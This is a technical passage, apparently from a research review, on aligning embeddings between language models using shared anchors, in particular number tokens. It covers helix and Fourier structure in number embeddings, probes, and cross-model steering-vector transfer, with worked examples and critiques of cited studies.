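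The two steps combine to give y = xA_Xᵀ(A_Yᵀ)⁻¹, which is a linear map from one model to the other, so the coverage problem returns. If the two models differ exactly by a rotation W, the formula becomes y = xPW, where P keeps the part of x in the directions spanned by the anchors and sets the rest to zero. In the earlier example with digits in four dimensions, "rain" and "bread" would both map to (0, 0.6, 0, 0), which is equally far from *pioggia* and *pane*.

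Anchors that are merely similar also cause problems, because inverting the table can magnify errors. The table's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, limits this magnification. For the ten digits with the tiny second circle, the condition number is 20, so after inversion an error in a weak direction is 20 times as large as the same error in a strong one.

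To lower the condition number, Maiorca and colleagues discard anchors that point in nearly the same direction as another anchor, or in nearly the opposite direction. This pruning also discards information, so they repeat it from several random starting points and average the resulting vectors. They tested this on five image encoders with 768 anchors. Stricter pruning made the inverse more stable and the rebuilt vectors more accurate. Fairly strict pruning with many repetitions worked best for translating between different encoders.

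### Growing a list of 15 anchors

Sometimes only a few counterparts are known. In *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) started with 15 known pairs of word vectors and looked for 285 more. They chose 285 random words in one set and used random vectors as initial guesses for their counterparts in the other. In each round, they computed the lists of cosines, matched the two vocabularies as well as possible and adjusted the guesses to bring the matched lists closer together. Finally, they replaced each guess with the nearest real word vector.

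| Anchors | Closest match is the word itself (1 = always) | Overlap of nearest neighbours (1 = identical) | Average cosine of the two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 known pairs | 0.11–0.15 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| 300 known pairs | 0.94–0.98 | 0.34–0.39 | 0.86 |
| 15 known pairs, 285 found | 0.99 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.94 |

The anchors found by the search did better than the known ones. The search helped less on reviews in English and Spanish. In one direction, it raised the F1 score from 0.44 with 15 anchors to 0.48, compared with 0.51 using all 300.

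The search starts from the 15 pairs and resembles the self-learning loop that made numerals work as anchors in word translation. Fifteen numbers might work as well, but nobody seems to have tried them. Even if they succeeded, we would again learn little about what numbers can determine alone.

With 15 anchors, a word's two lists had an average cosine of 0.85 (last column of the table), almost the same as with 300, but they rarely identified the word. When anchors are few or much alike, even unrelated words can have very similar lists. A high cosine between two models' lists is therefore weak evidence of successful alignment unless the lists of different words are clearly less alike.

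### Learned anchors and whitening

Until recently, most of this work used image encoders, word vectors and fairly small text encoders. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* that the standard method does badly on models that generate text. They attribute this to the random choice of anchors and the use of cosine similarity, and replace both.

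Their anchors are weighted averages of many texts. They take K texts that every model has processed and put the vectors from model i in a table Xᵢ. The anchors for that model are the rows of

Aᵢ = PXᵢ,

where each row of P contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The same P applies to every model, so an anchor that is 30% one sentence and 70% another has that composition everywhere. Averaging also cancels some of the peculiarities of individual vectors. They call the method PARAM and train P to spread the anchors over the space, to keep them at right angles to each other and to control their lengths. An optional further term rewards matching lists for the same text in different models.

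In place of the cosine, they use a whitened inner product:

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)

Here μ is the model's average vector and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. Dividing by Σ, or whitening, shrinks directions with a lot of variation and enlarges those with little. Suppose another model has the same vectors after a stretch, rotation and shift, so that each x becomes Mx + c with M invertible. Its covariance is then MΣMᵀ, and the similarity is

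(x − μ)ᵀMᵀ(MΣMᵀ)⁻¹M(a − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ),

the same as before. Cosines survive only rotations, reflections and changes of overall size.

To test this, Svendsen and colleagues gave 3,300 English sentences, generated from templates, to two sizes of GPT-2, to TinyLlama and to a small Gemma model. For each test sentence, they checked whether its list in one model was closest to the list for the same sentence in a second model, which they had left out when training P. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for some pairs of models.

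| From | To | Random anchors, cosines | PARAM, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | TinyLlama | 1.7 | 95.7 |
| GPT-2 | Gemma | 1.8 | 87.6 |
| TinyLlama | GPT-2 | 0.5 | 93.4 |
| TinyLlama | Gemma | 9.9 | 87.6 |
| Gemma | GPT-2 | 0.3 | 81.6 |
| Gemma | TinyLlama | 0.9 | 84.2 |

The standard method did little better than guessing for most pairs. In a separate test with 300 anchors, a classifier trained on English reviews scored 68.6% on French reviews with the standard method and 92.0% with PARAM. A classifier trained on ordinary French vectors scored 93.8%.

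It's less clear which change produced the gain. In image experiments that varied the two changes separately, learned anchors with cosines did about as well as random anchors with cosines. Whitening with random anchors improved matching but often gave lower classification accuracy than plain cosines. Only learned anchors combined with whitening worked well throughout. Whitening also includes subtracting the average vector, which wasn't tested alone. In language models, where most vectors point in broadly the same direction, this subtraction might account for a good part of the gain. The template sentences are also much less varied than ordinary text.

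### Five model families and 300 shared prompts

Researchers can also use anchors to transfer a direction between models instead of a whole vocabulary. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) does this with models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. Its anchors are 300 prompts, 20 from each of 15 benchmarks in HELM, a large collection of tests for language models.

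They studied ten contrasts, such as harmful against harmless requests or positive against negative sentences. In each model, they subtracted the average activation for one side of the contrast from the average for the other. They turned the resulting direction into a list of cosines to the 300 anchors and averaged the lists from several models into one list c. For a new model with the table of anchors Â, the steering vector is

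v = Âᵀc,

which adds up the new model's anchor vectors, each weighted by its entry in c.

For the same contrast, the lists from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine of 0.79. Gemma's average cosine with the others was 0.19. These averages are probably a little too high, because Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that made the lists agree best. Their detection results depend less on that choice, since using the same relative depth in every model gave almost the same accuracy.

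To detect the contrasts, they trained classifiers on the lists from four models and applied them to the fifth. The classifiers picked the right one of the ten contrasts 80 to 86% of the time for every model except Gemma. For Gemma, they were right 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The carried-over steering vectors also worked, though less well than a model's own. In Mistral, changing the strength of the carried-over refusal vector from −5 to +5 raised the refusal rate from 64% to 86%. The same change raised it from 58% to 89% with a vector made from Mistral's own examples, and from 79% to 82% with a random vector. On JailbreakBench, another set of requests, the carried-over vector raised the rate from 22% to 65%. These rates count every answer that a safety classifier labelled safe, so they may include answers that were not refusals.

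With as few as 75 anchors, detection accuracy for Mistral was 83.2%, nearly the same as the 84.3% with 600. Those 75 included five prompts from each of the 15 benchmarks, so other sets of 75 might not work as well. The anchors also clearly covered the relevant subjects. Eighty of the 300 prompts came from safety tests, and some of the benchmarks that supplied anchors, such as GSM8K and MMLU, also supplied examples for the contrasts. Kim and Han did make sure that no prompt appeared in both the anchors and the tests.

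### If every anchor is a number

None of these experiments used a list of numbers as anchors, so the rest of this section is inference. We can add a third word, "wheat", to the earlier example, where the digits 0 to 9 lie on a circle in the first two of four coordinates.

| Word | Vector | Length | Dot product with 0 | Dot product with 1 | Cosine with 0 | Cosine with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
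| rain | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| bread | (0.6, 0, 0, −0.8) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| wheat | (0.6, 0, 0, −0.45) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The three words have identical dot products with the digits because they differ only in the last two coordinates, where every digit's vector is zero. The cosines for "wheat" differ from those for the other two words, but only because its vector is shorter. The cosines are the same for "rain" and "bread", and they don't show that "wheat" points in nearly the same direction as "bread".

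This holds for any anchors. Write a vector as x = p + q, where p lies in the directions that the anchors span and q is perpendicular to all of them. Then

x · a = p · a, and cos(x, a) = p · a / (‖a‖ √(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)).

The dot product doesn't depend on q, and the cosine depends only on its length. With numbers as anchors, the part of a word's vector outside the span of the number vectors would affect the list of cosines only through its length, which scales the whole list up or down.

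### Numbers that resemble one another

Even the directions that numbers do span may be hard to use. If the anchors a and b for 511 and 512 have length 1 and a cosine of 0.98, then ‖a − b‖ = √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2. The two entries in the list can therefore differ by at most 0.2 for any word vector of length 1. In 4,096 dimensions the typical difference would be far smaller, about 0.2/√4096 = 0.003, because few words point along the exact direction of a − b. Small discrepancies between two models could easily be larger than that.

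Suppose a thousand numbers all have cosines of 0.98 with each other. By the formula used earlier, their effective rank is 1.04, so the thousand entries in each list amount to little more than one independent entry. Pruning the anchors until all their cosines with each other were below 0.9 would not help, because only one number would remain.

Much of this similarity may come from something all numbers share, and subtracting the average number vector would remove it. But ordinary words, measured from that new centre, might then all lie in roughly the same direction, so their lists would look alike for a different reason. Subtracting separate averages from the numbers and the words would avoid this, but the lists would then reflect only how individual numbers differ, such as in size or last digit, and few words probably vary much along those directions.

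Whitening helps if numbers vary only slightly in some directions but vary the same way in both models. In the example with the tiny second circle, the digits' variance is 0.5 in each of the first two coordinates and 0.00125 in each of the last two. Whitening with these variances boosts the last two coordinates by a factor of 400 relative to the first two, which makes "rain" and "bread" easy to tell apart. It boosts errors in those coordinates by the same factor, so a direction in which the errors are as large as the signal remains just as unreliable.

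Svendsen and colleagues limit the boost by mixing the covariance matrix with a uniform one. With their setting of 15%, the factor of 400 would fall to about 12. This protects against errors but removes most of the correction. If the digits don't vary at all in some direction, a − μ is zero there, and whitening can't change that. Computing Σ from general text has the same limit, because it only rescales directions that the anchors already measure.

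Learned anchors cannot supply the missing directions either, because a weighted average of the numbers' vectors stays within the directions those vectors already span. Svendsen and colleagues list this dependence on the original texts as a limitation. In their image experiments, about 5 to 15 examples per coordinate were enough for nearly the best results. For a model of width 4,096, that ratio would mean roughly 20,000 to 61,000 examples, while the numbers from 0 to 999 would provide only about one example for every four coordinates.

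The formula v = Âᵀc would also distort steering vectors. It uses no inverse, so it gives the most weight to the directions in which the anchors vary most. With the ten digits as anchors, the tiny circle included, turning "rain" into a list and back changes (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) into roughly (3, 0, 0.01, 0). The result lies almost entirely in the main circle, although more than half of the original vector's length lay outside it. A refusal vector rebuilt from numbers could likewise point mostly along the directions that distinguish one number from another.

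A small experiment could measure how serious this problem is for real number vectors. It would repeat the comparison of word2vec and FastText with 300 numerals in place of the 300 random words, then count how often a word's closest match in the other model is the word itself. The average cosine between a word's two lists of similarities would be a poor measure, since it could be high even if almost no words matched themselves.

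## How alike number representations are in Llama, OLMo and Phi models

A map fitted on numbers can work only if the two models arrange their number vectors in much the same way. Štefánik and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling the number representations of different language models "interchangeable". They studied the embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3 (Meta), OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) and Phi 4 (Microsoft) families. Each model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so the lists of anchors match exactly.

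### A line and four circles

If we count from 0 around a clock face with ten positions, 7, 17 and 27 all land on the same position because they have the same last digit. A face with two positions separates even numbers from odd ones. The number of positions is the period, T. A number a lies at an angle of 360° × a/T, and the cosine and sine of this angle give its place on the circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe number vectors using four such circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a straight line along which numbers increase. This gives each number nine coordinates, which they list as B(a). The table shows the lists for 17, 27 and 18.

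| Coordinate | 17 | 27 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 17 | 27 | 18 |
| Period 2, cosine | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Period 2, sine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period 5, cosine | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Period 5, sine | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| Period 10, cosine | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| Period 10, sine | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Period 100, cosine | 0.48 | −0.13 | 0.43 |
| Period 100, sine | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

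The numbers 17 and 27 share the same position on each of the three small circles and differ only on the line and the large circle. The numbers 17 and 18 are close together on the line and the large circle, but lie on opposite sides of the circle for period 2. The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine coordinates contain information.

The model's vector for a is then approximately

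h(a) = C · B(a),

where C is a table with one column for each coordinate. Each column is a direction in the model's activation space, and its length shows how strongly the model's vectors vary with that coordinate. Going from 17 to 27 adds 10 times the column for the line, subtracts 0.61 times the column for the cosine of period 100 and adds 0.12 times the column for its sine. With a single circle and a line, the numbers would lie along a spring-shaped curve, or helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full pattern a generalised helix.

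B(a) is the same for every model that follows this pattern, but C differs between models. If C_A and C_B are the tables for models A and B, and C_A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C_A, then the linear map C_B C_A⁺ takes A's helix to B's. This map is a rotation on the span of C_A's columns only if those columns have the same lengths and the same angles to each other as the columns of C_B.

### How the pattern came to light

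Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found the circles by looking for repetition. They took the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI, and listed each coordinate's values in the order of the numbers. A Fourier transform splits such a list into waves of different periods and measures the strength of each. Combining the strengths over all coordinates gave clear peaks, or Fourier spikes, at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Any pattern that depends on the last digit and isn't a smooth wave also contains shorter waves that fit into 10 a whole number of times, such as the one with period 2.5. Zhou and colleagues also plotted other models and found similar spikes, but did not measure how similar they were.

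They also showed that the embeddings help a model learn to add. When they trained a small version of GPT-2 on addition from random weights, it answered 54% of the test problems correctly. When they kept its pre-trained embeddings fixed and trained everything else from random weights, it answered all of them correctly in each of five runs. This resembles moving a number representation into a new model, but it didn't require a map because the new model's other weights adapted to the embeddings during training.

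Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same periods after the first layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Their Fourier analysis was somewhat fragile. The spike at period 2 appeared when they used 360 numbers but not when they used 361, probably because 361 numbers don't divide into whole periods of 2. They got better evidence by replacing the vector for a number with its helix version, which preserved most of the vector's effect on the model's answers to addition problems. This also worked in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It didn't work when they fitted the helix to the same numbers in random order, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

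Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, turned the pattern into a probe that reads a number from its embedding. Each model has only one embedding for 42, so an ordinary classifier that has never seen 42 in training can't learn to recognise it. Their sinusoidal probe avoids this with a fixed table S, which lists sines and cosines of many periods for every number. It compares

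W_in x with W_out s(n) for every n from 0 to 999,

where x is the embedding, s(n) is the entry for n in S, and W_in and W_out are learned tables that convert both to 100 coordinates. The probe's answer is the n with the largest dot product. Because S has an entry for 42 whether or not 42 was in the training data, the probe can identify numbers that it has not seen.

Kadlčík and colleagues split the numbers into 20 groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the others. For the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread only four of the thousand numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers to fit the pattern better, the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The probe scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so its accuracy must come from the way the embeddings are arranged.

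Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 32B had embeddings that showed little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe did badly on them. The model still made errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions, so good arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a model's numbers lie on these circles. Someone who wants to use numbers as anchors would have to check each model first.

### Similarities and frequencies across eight models

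Štefánik and colleagues measured how closely the number embeddings of each pair of models agree, since models can share a general pattern but differ in detail. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the cosine between the embeddings of every two numbers within each model, then correlates the two models' lists of cosines. A thousand numbers give 499,500 cosines per model. The researchers used a rank correlation, so only the order of the cosines matters.

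The baseline was the same measurement on 1,000 random tokens that all eight models share. Numbers scored higher than these tokens for every pair of models, including pairs from different families. Some models, especially those in the Phi family, had representations less similar to those of the others.

A high score suggests that a good map exists for numbers. If two models had identical tables of cosines and each number's vector had the same length in both, some rotation would move every number exactly onto its counterpart. But the score compares the ranks of the cosines rather than their values, so it is weaker evidence. Three pairs of numbers with cosines of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in one model and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in the other would get a perfect score, although no rotation could align them exactly.

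A fairly high score can also come from very little shared structure. Suppose that in both models, pairs of numbers with equally many digits have higher cosines than pairs with different digit counts, and the cosines are otherwise unrelated. Of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, 81.8% have equally many digits, mostly because 900 of the numbers have three. The rank correlation would then be 3 × 0.818 × 0.182, or about 0.45. The real models clearly have more in common than this, but the example shows that zero is the wrong baseline for RSA scores on numbers.

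Štefánik and colleagues also compared the models by frequency. They reduced each model's embeddings to their main directions of variation, applied a Fourier transform and ranked the resulting frequencies by strength. The 63 strongest were the same in all eight models, which the researchers describe as perfect agreement.

Shared frequencies guarantee less than RSA does, however. Suppose that two models both place numbers on circles with periods 10 and 100, but with different radii:

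| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the circle for period 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Radius of the circle for period 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Cosine between 17 and 27 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Cosine between 17 and 18 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Models A and B have the same two frequencies, so their sets agree perfectly. But 17 is closer to 27 than to 18 in model A, and closer to 18 in model B. No rotation can turn one arrangement into the other, but an affine map can, so an affine map could be the better choice for numbers even where the frequencies match.

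Štefánik and colleagues tried different lengths for the list of strongest frequencies and chose 63 because it was the largest with full agreement. The agreement at 63 is therefore not an independent test, but it can hardly be a coincidence. A list of 1,000 values has 500 different frequencies besides zero, and two random choices of 63 from these would have only about eight in common.

Some of this agreement may have little to do with what the models learn about arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found spikes at the same periods in a count of how often each number occurs in text, with no model involved.

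Agreement between models declines for longer lists of frequencies, and beyond about 250 frequencies, random tokens agree more than numbers do. Štefánik and colleagues respond that a few strong frequencies account for most of the variation in number embeddings, so the weak ones matter less. This is a reasonable answer to whether models represent numbers similarly, but it is less reassuring for anchors, because any coverage beyond the few strong frequencies would have to come from the weaker ones.

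### Are random tokens a fair comparison?

Random tokens are a natural first comparison because they show how similar two models are in general, though numbers differ from them in at least two ways that have nothing to do with being numbers.

The Fourier transform depends on the order of the numbers. If neighbouring items on a list have similar vectors, the longest periods will be strong in every model. This would hold for years, ages or any other list along which meaning changes gradually, so long periods probably account for some of the 63 shared frequencies. In a list of random tokens, which has no such order, strength is spread much more evenly over the frequencies, as Štefánik and colleagues observed. Small differences then determine which frequencies are in the top 63, so two models could arrange random words quite similarly and still have different top frequencies.

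If we shuffled the numbers in the same way for both models, the cosines between the numbers would stay the same, and so would the RSA score. The models' frequencies would also still agree if the models differed exactly by a rotation. But with real models, shuffling would flatten the peaks, so small differences between the models could change the ranking. The agreement would probably fall a long way even though no vector had changed. A shuffled list would therefore be a useful control, because it would separate the effect of the order from that of similar geometry.

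Numbers also form a single category, while a random sample mixes pieces of words, names, punctuation and perhaps fragments of code, which models trained on different text may represent quite differently. A fairer test would compare numbers with other lists from one category, such as first names or cities, and with ordered lists, such as months or letters of the alphabet. The ordered lists would be much shorter, so the list of numbers would have to be shortened to match. If cities had RSA scores as high as numbers, there would be little reason to prefer numbers as anchors, since cities probably vary in more directions.

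These objections apply to the claim that numbers are special in being represented alike across models, which a comparison with random tokens alone can't establish. They don't undermine the finding that models represent numbers alike.

### Probes moved between layers

Embeddings are only the start of the computation, and a useful map would often have to relate activations from the middle layers of two models. Štefánik and colleagues therefore trained sinusoidal probes on the activations at each layer, using numbers in arithmetic problems and in ordinary text such as recipes. They tested the probes on 100 numbers held out from training.

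In ordinary text, the probes identified these held-out numbers with more than 90% accuracy at most layers of the six models tested. Accuracy fell below 70% in only three cases, and most of the weaker results came from the first or last layer. Because the probes themselves make mistakes, these figures are lower limits on how accurately the activations represent the numbers.

A probe trained on one layer usually worked very well on nearby layers of the same model, but much less well when the first or last layer was involved. Transfer between layers was weakest in OLMo 2 1B. In three models, a probe trained on all layers except one was 95 to 100% accurate on the omitted layer when it was a middle layer.

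The layers of one model all add to the same running sum, so the same directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Štefánik and colleagues traced the consistency across layers mainly to this running sum. Within a layer, the attention mechanism's output largely broke the wave pattern, and the block of computation that follows it restored much of it. Different models don't share a running sum, so consistency across one model's layers is little evidence that a probe could also move between models.

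Two separately trained models don't share a running sum, so a probe for one would not work on the other without a fitted map between them. None of the experiments, including those in the appendix, applies a probe from one model to another. The word "interchangeable" is well supported for the middle layers of a single model. The evidence also shows that different models arrange numbers similarly, but nobody has yet tested whether one model's representations can replace another's.

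One could test this fairly simply by fitting a map between two models on 900 numbers, translating the vectors of the remaining 100 and reading them with the second model's own probe. If the probe read them correctly, that would establish that numbers can be exchanged between models. Comparing a rotation with an affine map would also show whether the circles have the same relative sizes in both models.

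### How many directions numbers share

The eight informative coordinates of the helix correspond to eight directions in a model's activation space. Llama 3.1 8B's activation space has 4,096 dimensions, so the helix occupies about 0.2% of them. If number vectors followed the formula exactly, matching them perfectly between two such models would still leave the other 4,088 directions undetermined.

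Actual number vectors vary in more directions than this. Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of the extra variation when they tested GPT-J on tasks other than adding two numbers. In each test, they gave the model a problem with the wrong number in it. They then replaced that number's vector with either the original vector for the right number, its helix version or a version that kept only the nine directions in which number vectors vary most. The table gives the largest increase, at any layer, in the model's score for the correct answer.

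| Task | Original vector | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| x, if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix has 86% of the original vector's effect for addition, but only 66% for multiplication by 1.5. It does better than the nine main directions on addition and worse on multiplication, so something that matters for multiplication must lie outside the helix. These tests used numbers below 100. GPT-J's vectors change abruptly at 100, which suggests that three-digit numbers lie in a somewhat different region, and the helix formula has no term for such a jump.

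We can put rough upper limits on the number of directions by making different assumptions about the vectors. Suppose each digit contributes a vector that depends on its place, so that 512 is the sum of vectors for 5 hundreds, 1 ten and 2 units. If we write 7 as 007, each place has ten possible vectors, which gives at most 9 directions per place after centring and 27 in total. If instead the 63 shared frequencies describe the vectors completely, the limit is 126 directions, because each frequency has a cosine and a sine.

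The last column of the table below uses the earlier formula for the angles that the anchors leave undetermined in a full rotation, assuming a width of 4,096.

| Assumption about number vectors | Directions, at most | Share of the width | Angles left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix with four periods | 8 | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| One vector per digit and place | 27 | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| 63 shared frequencies | 126 | 3.1% | 93.9% |
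| No pattern at all | 999 | 24.4% | 57.2% |

Nobody seems to have measured where real pairs of models fall in this table. The sinusoidal probe gives a hint. It converts each embedding to 100 coordinates and still identifies nearly every number in most models, so 100 directions are enough to tell the numbers apart, but the embeddings may also vary in other directions that the probe doesn't need.

The number of directions may also depend on the layer. According to Štefánik and colleagues, the smallest Llama model spreads information about numbers over many features in its embeddings but only a few in its middle layers. OLMo 2 7B and a Phi model with 15 billion parameters used more features than this in their middle layers. If the smallest Llama model is typical, numbers would cover the fewest directions in the layers where researchers most often apply steering vectors.

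Only variation that both models share helps fit a map between them. If numbers vary along a direction in one model and nothing similar happens in the other, that direction only adds error to the fit. Numbers also vary more along some shared directions than others. In GPT-J, the columns of C grow roughly with the period, so numbers vary less on the circles for periods 2 and 5 than on the circle for period 100.

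A map fitted on numbers could be very accurate within the strongest shared directions. A thousand anchors for eight directions gives 125 per direction, so independent errors would largely average out. The models agree less in the weaker directions, so Procrustes could fit a rotation largely to errors there, as in the earlier four-dimensional example. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty would mostly ignore them.

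## When number representations converge and when they only appear to

Two models can have the same Fourier spikes and still arrange their numbers differently. Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of agreement. Models converge spectrally if their number embeddings have spikes at the same periods. They converge geometrically if a linear probe can sort each model's numbers into residue classes, such as the ten classes of numbers with the same last digit. The researchers found spectral convergence almost everywhere in their experiments, but geometric convergence only under some conditions.

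### Spikes in a plain count

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 occur in transformers such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in models of other designs such as Mamba, and in older word vectors such as FastText. They also appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

A likely reason is that people prefer round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.7 million numbers in a collection of British speech and writing. Round numbers were more common than other numbers of similar size, and small numbers were more common than large ones.

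Suppose every multiple of 10 occurs twice as often as any other number, and all the others are equally common. The Fourier transform of these counts has equally high peaks at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. The peak at period 2 appears even though 3 is as common as 4, because every multiple of 10 is even.

These counts would be a poor guide to a number's last digit. The best rule could recognise multiples of 10 but would have to give every other number the same answer, because those numbers all have the same count. It would be right for 20% of numbers, compared with 10% for guessing.

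### What the theorem says about spikes and probes

To compare probes with different numbers of classes, Fu and colleagues use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Here T is the number of classes. Guessing gives a κ of 0% and a perfect probe gives 100%, so the rule that was right for 20% of the numbers has a κ of 11%.

Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for n from 0 to N − 1, where N is a multiple of T. The Fourier transform gives each frequency ν a coefficient

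F_ν = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) exp(−2πiνn).

The frequency 1/T belongs to period T, and its multiples belong to the shorter waves within it. The total strength of these waves is

Φ_T = ‖F_{1/T}‖² + ‖F_{2/T}‖² + … + ‖F_{(T−1)/T}‖².

Now let μ_r be the average embedding of the numbers with remainder r, and μ the average of all the numbers. Then

(1/T) Σᵣ ‖μ_r − μ‖² = Φ_T / N.

A wave that repeats every T numbers has the same value for every member of a residue class, while all other waves in the transform cancel out when we average over the class. The strength at period T therefore depends only on how far apart the class averages are, whereas a probe's accuracy also depends on how widely the numbers in each class scatter around their average.

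Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. If Φ_T = 0, the class averages coincide and no linear probe can do better than chance.
2. For any T of at least 2, any C and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

The first part is slightly too strong. If the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 are at −3, 1, 1 and 1 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 are at 3, −1, −1 and −1, both classes average 0, so Φ₂ = 0. Yet the rule "positive means even" is right for six of the eight numbers. Equal averages rule out a perfect score, because a boundary with all even numbers on one side and all odd numbers on the other would also separate their averages. Any probe that compares class averages also fails when they are equal.

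### Eight numbers on a line

To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues write each number as n = r + mT, where r is its remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below it. They then place the number on a line at

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

With eight numbers, T = 2 and A = 1, a small and a large B give these positions:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
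| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| B = 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

For T = 2, Φ₂ is the squared difference between the sums of the even numbers' positions and the odd numbers' positions, divided by N. This is (0.6 − 4.6)²/8 = 2 in the first row and (18 − 22)²/8 = 2 in the second, so both rows have the same strength at period 2.

With B = 0.1, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.3 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.3, so a boundary at 0.65 separates them. With B = 3, even and odd numbers alternate along the line. A linear rule for two classes has only one boundary, so it can get at most five of the eight numbers right, for example by classifying only 0 as even.

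In general, a linear classifier cuts a line into at most T intervals, one for each class. Every complete run of T neighbours contains one number from each class, so only the ends of the intervals can raise the accuracy above chance. The upper limit is

1/T + (T − 1)/N,

or 10.9% for last digits and a thousand numbers. Making A larger increases Φ_T without raising this limit, as long as B is more than (T − 1)A.

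The proof keeps the strength at period T fixed but doesn't ensure that it stands out from the strength at other periods. With B = 3, the strength at period 2.67 is 5.3, so the strength of 2 at period 2 is no longer a spike. In long lists with T = 10, the proof's condition on B allows the amplitude at period 10 to be only about 11% higher than at neighbouring periods. The theorem shows that a strong periodic component doesn't guarantee separable classes, but the evidence that an obvious spike can occur without separable classes comes from trained networks.

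### Four designs trained on the same text

Fu and colleagues trained networks of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. These included a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent designs. The LSTM dates from 1997, and the one trained here was somewhat smaller, with 232 million parameters. Muon and AdamW are optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training.

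The table gives κ in percent for probes that identify a number's last digit.

| Design | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0 |

Muon gave better results than AdamW for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, but worse results for Mamba-2. The choice of optimizer hardly changed the Fourier spectra. word2vec vectors trained on the same text had clear spikes but a κ of only 29.3%.

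The LSTM had a stronger period-10 component than the transformer, yet its probes performed near chance for every divisor. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts, so Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings contain little information beyond how common each number is.

They also compared the networks by Fisher's ratio, which divides the variance between class averages by the variance within classes, along the direction where this ratio is highest. The LSTM's ratio was about a hundred times lower than the transformer's. Let v_max and v_min be the largest and smallest variances within classes in any direction. Fisher's ratio J must then satisfy

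Φ_T / ((T − 1) N v_max) ≤ J ≤ Φ_T / (N v_min).

In the LSTM, v_max was 8,569 times v_min. For T = 10, the upper limit is therefore about 77,000 times the lower one, so knowing the strength of the spike barely helps predict how well a probe will do.

Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which provide the running sum across layers described earlier, raised κ to 85% for telling odd from even numbers and 39% for last digits, and lowered the ratio of v_max to v_min to 1,048. The failure therefore seems to depend partly on the missing running sum rather than on recurrence itself. Current language models generally have residual connections, so the LSTM is more useful as a warning about Fourier spikes than as a prediction for these models.

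Even the transformer's result varies with the divisor. Its κ was 96.1% for division by 2 and 85.4% for division by 10, but only 63.5% for division by 5. The probe for division by 10, which predicts the last digit, was right 86.9% of the time, and the probe for division by 5 was right 70.8% of the time. This looks odd because the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5.

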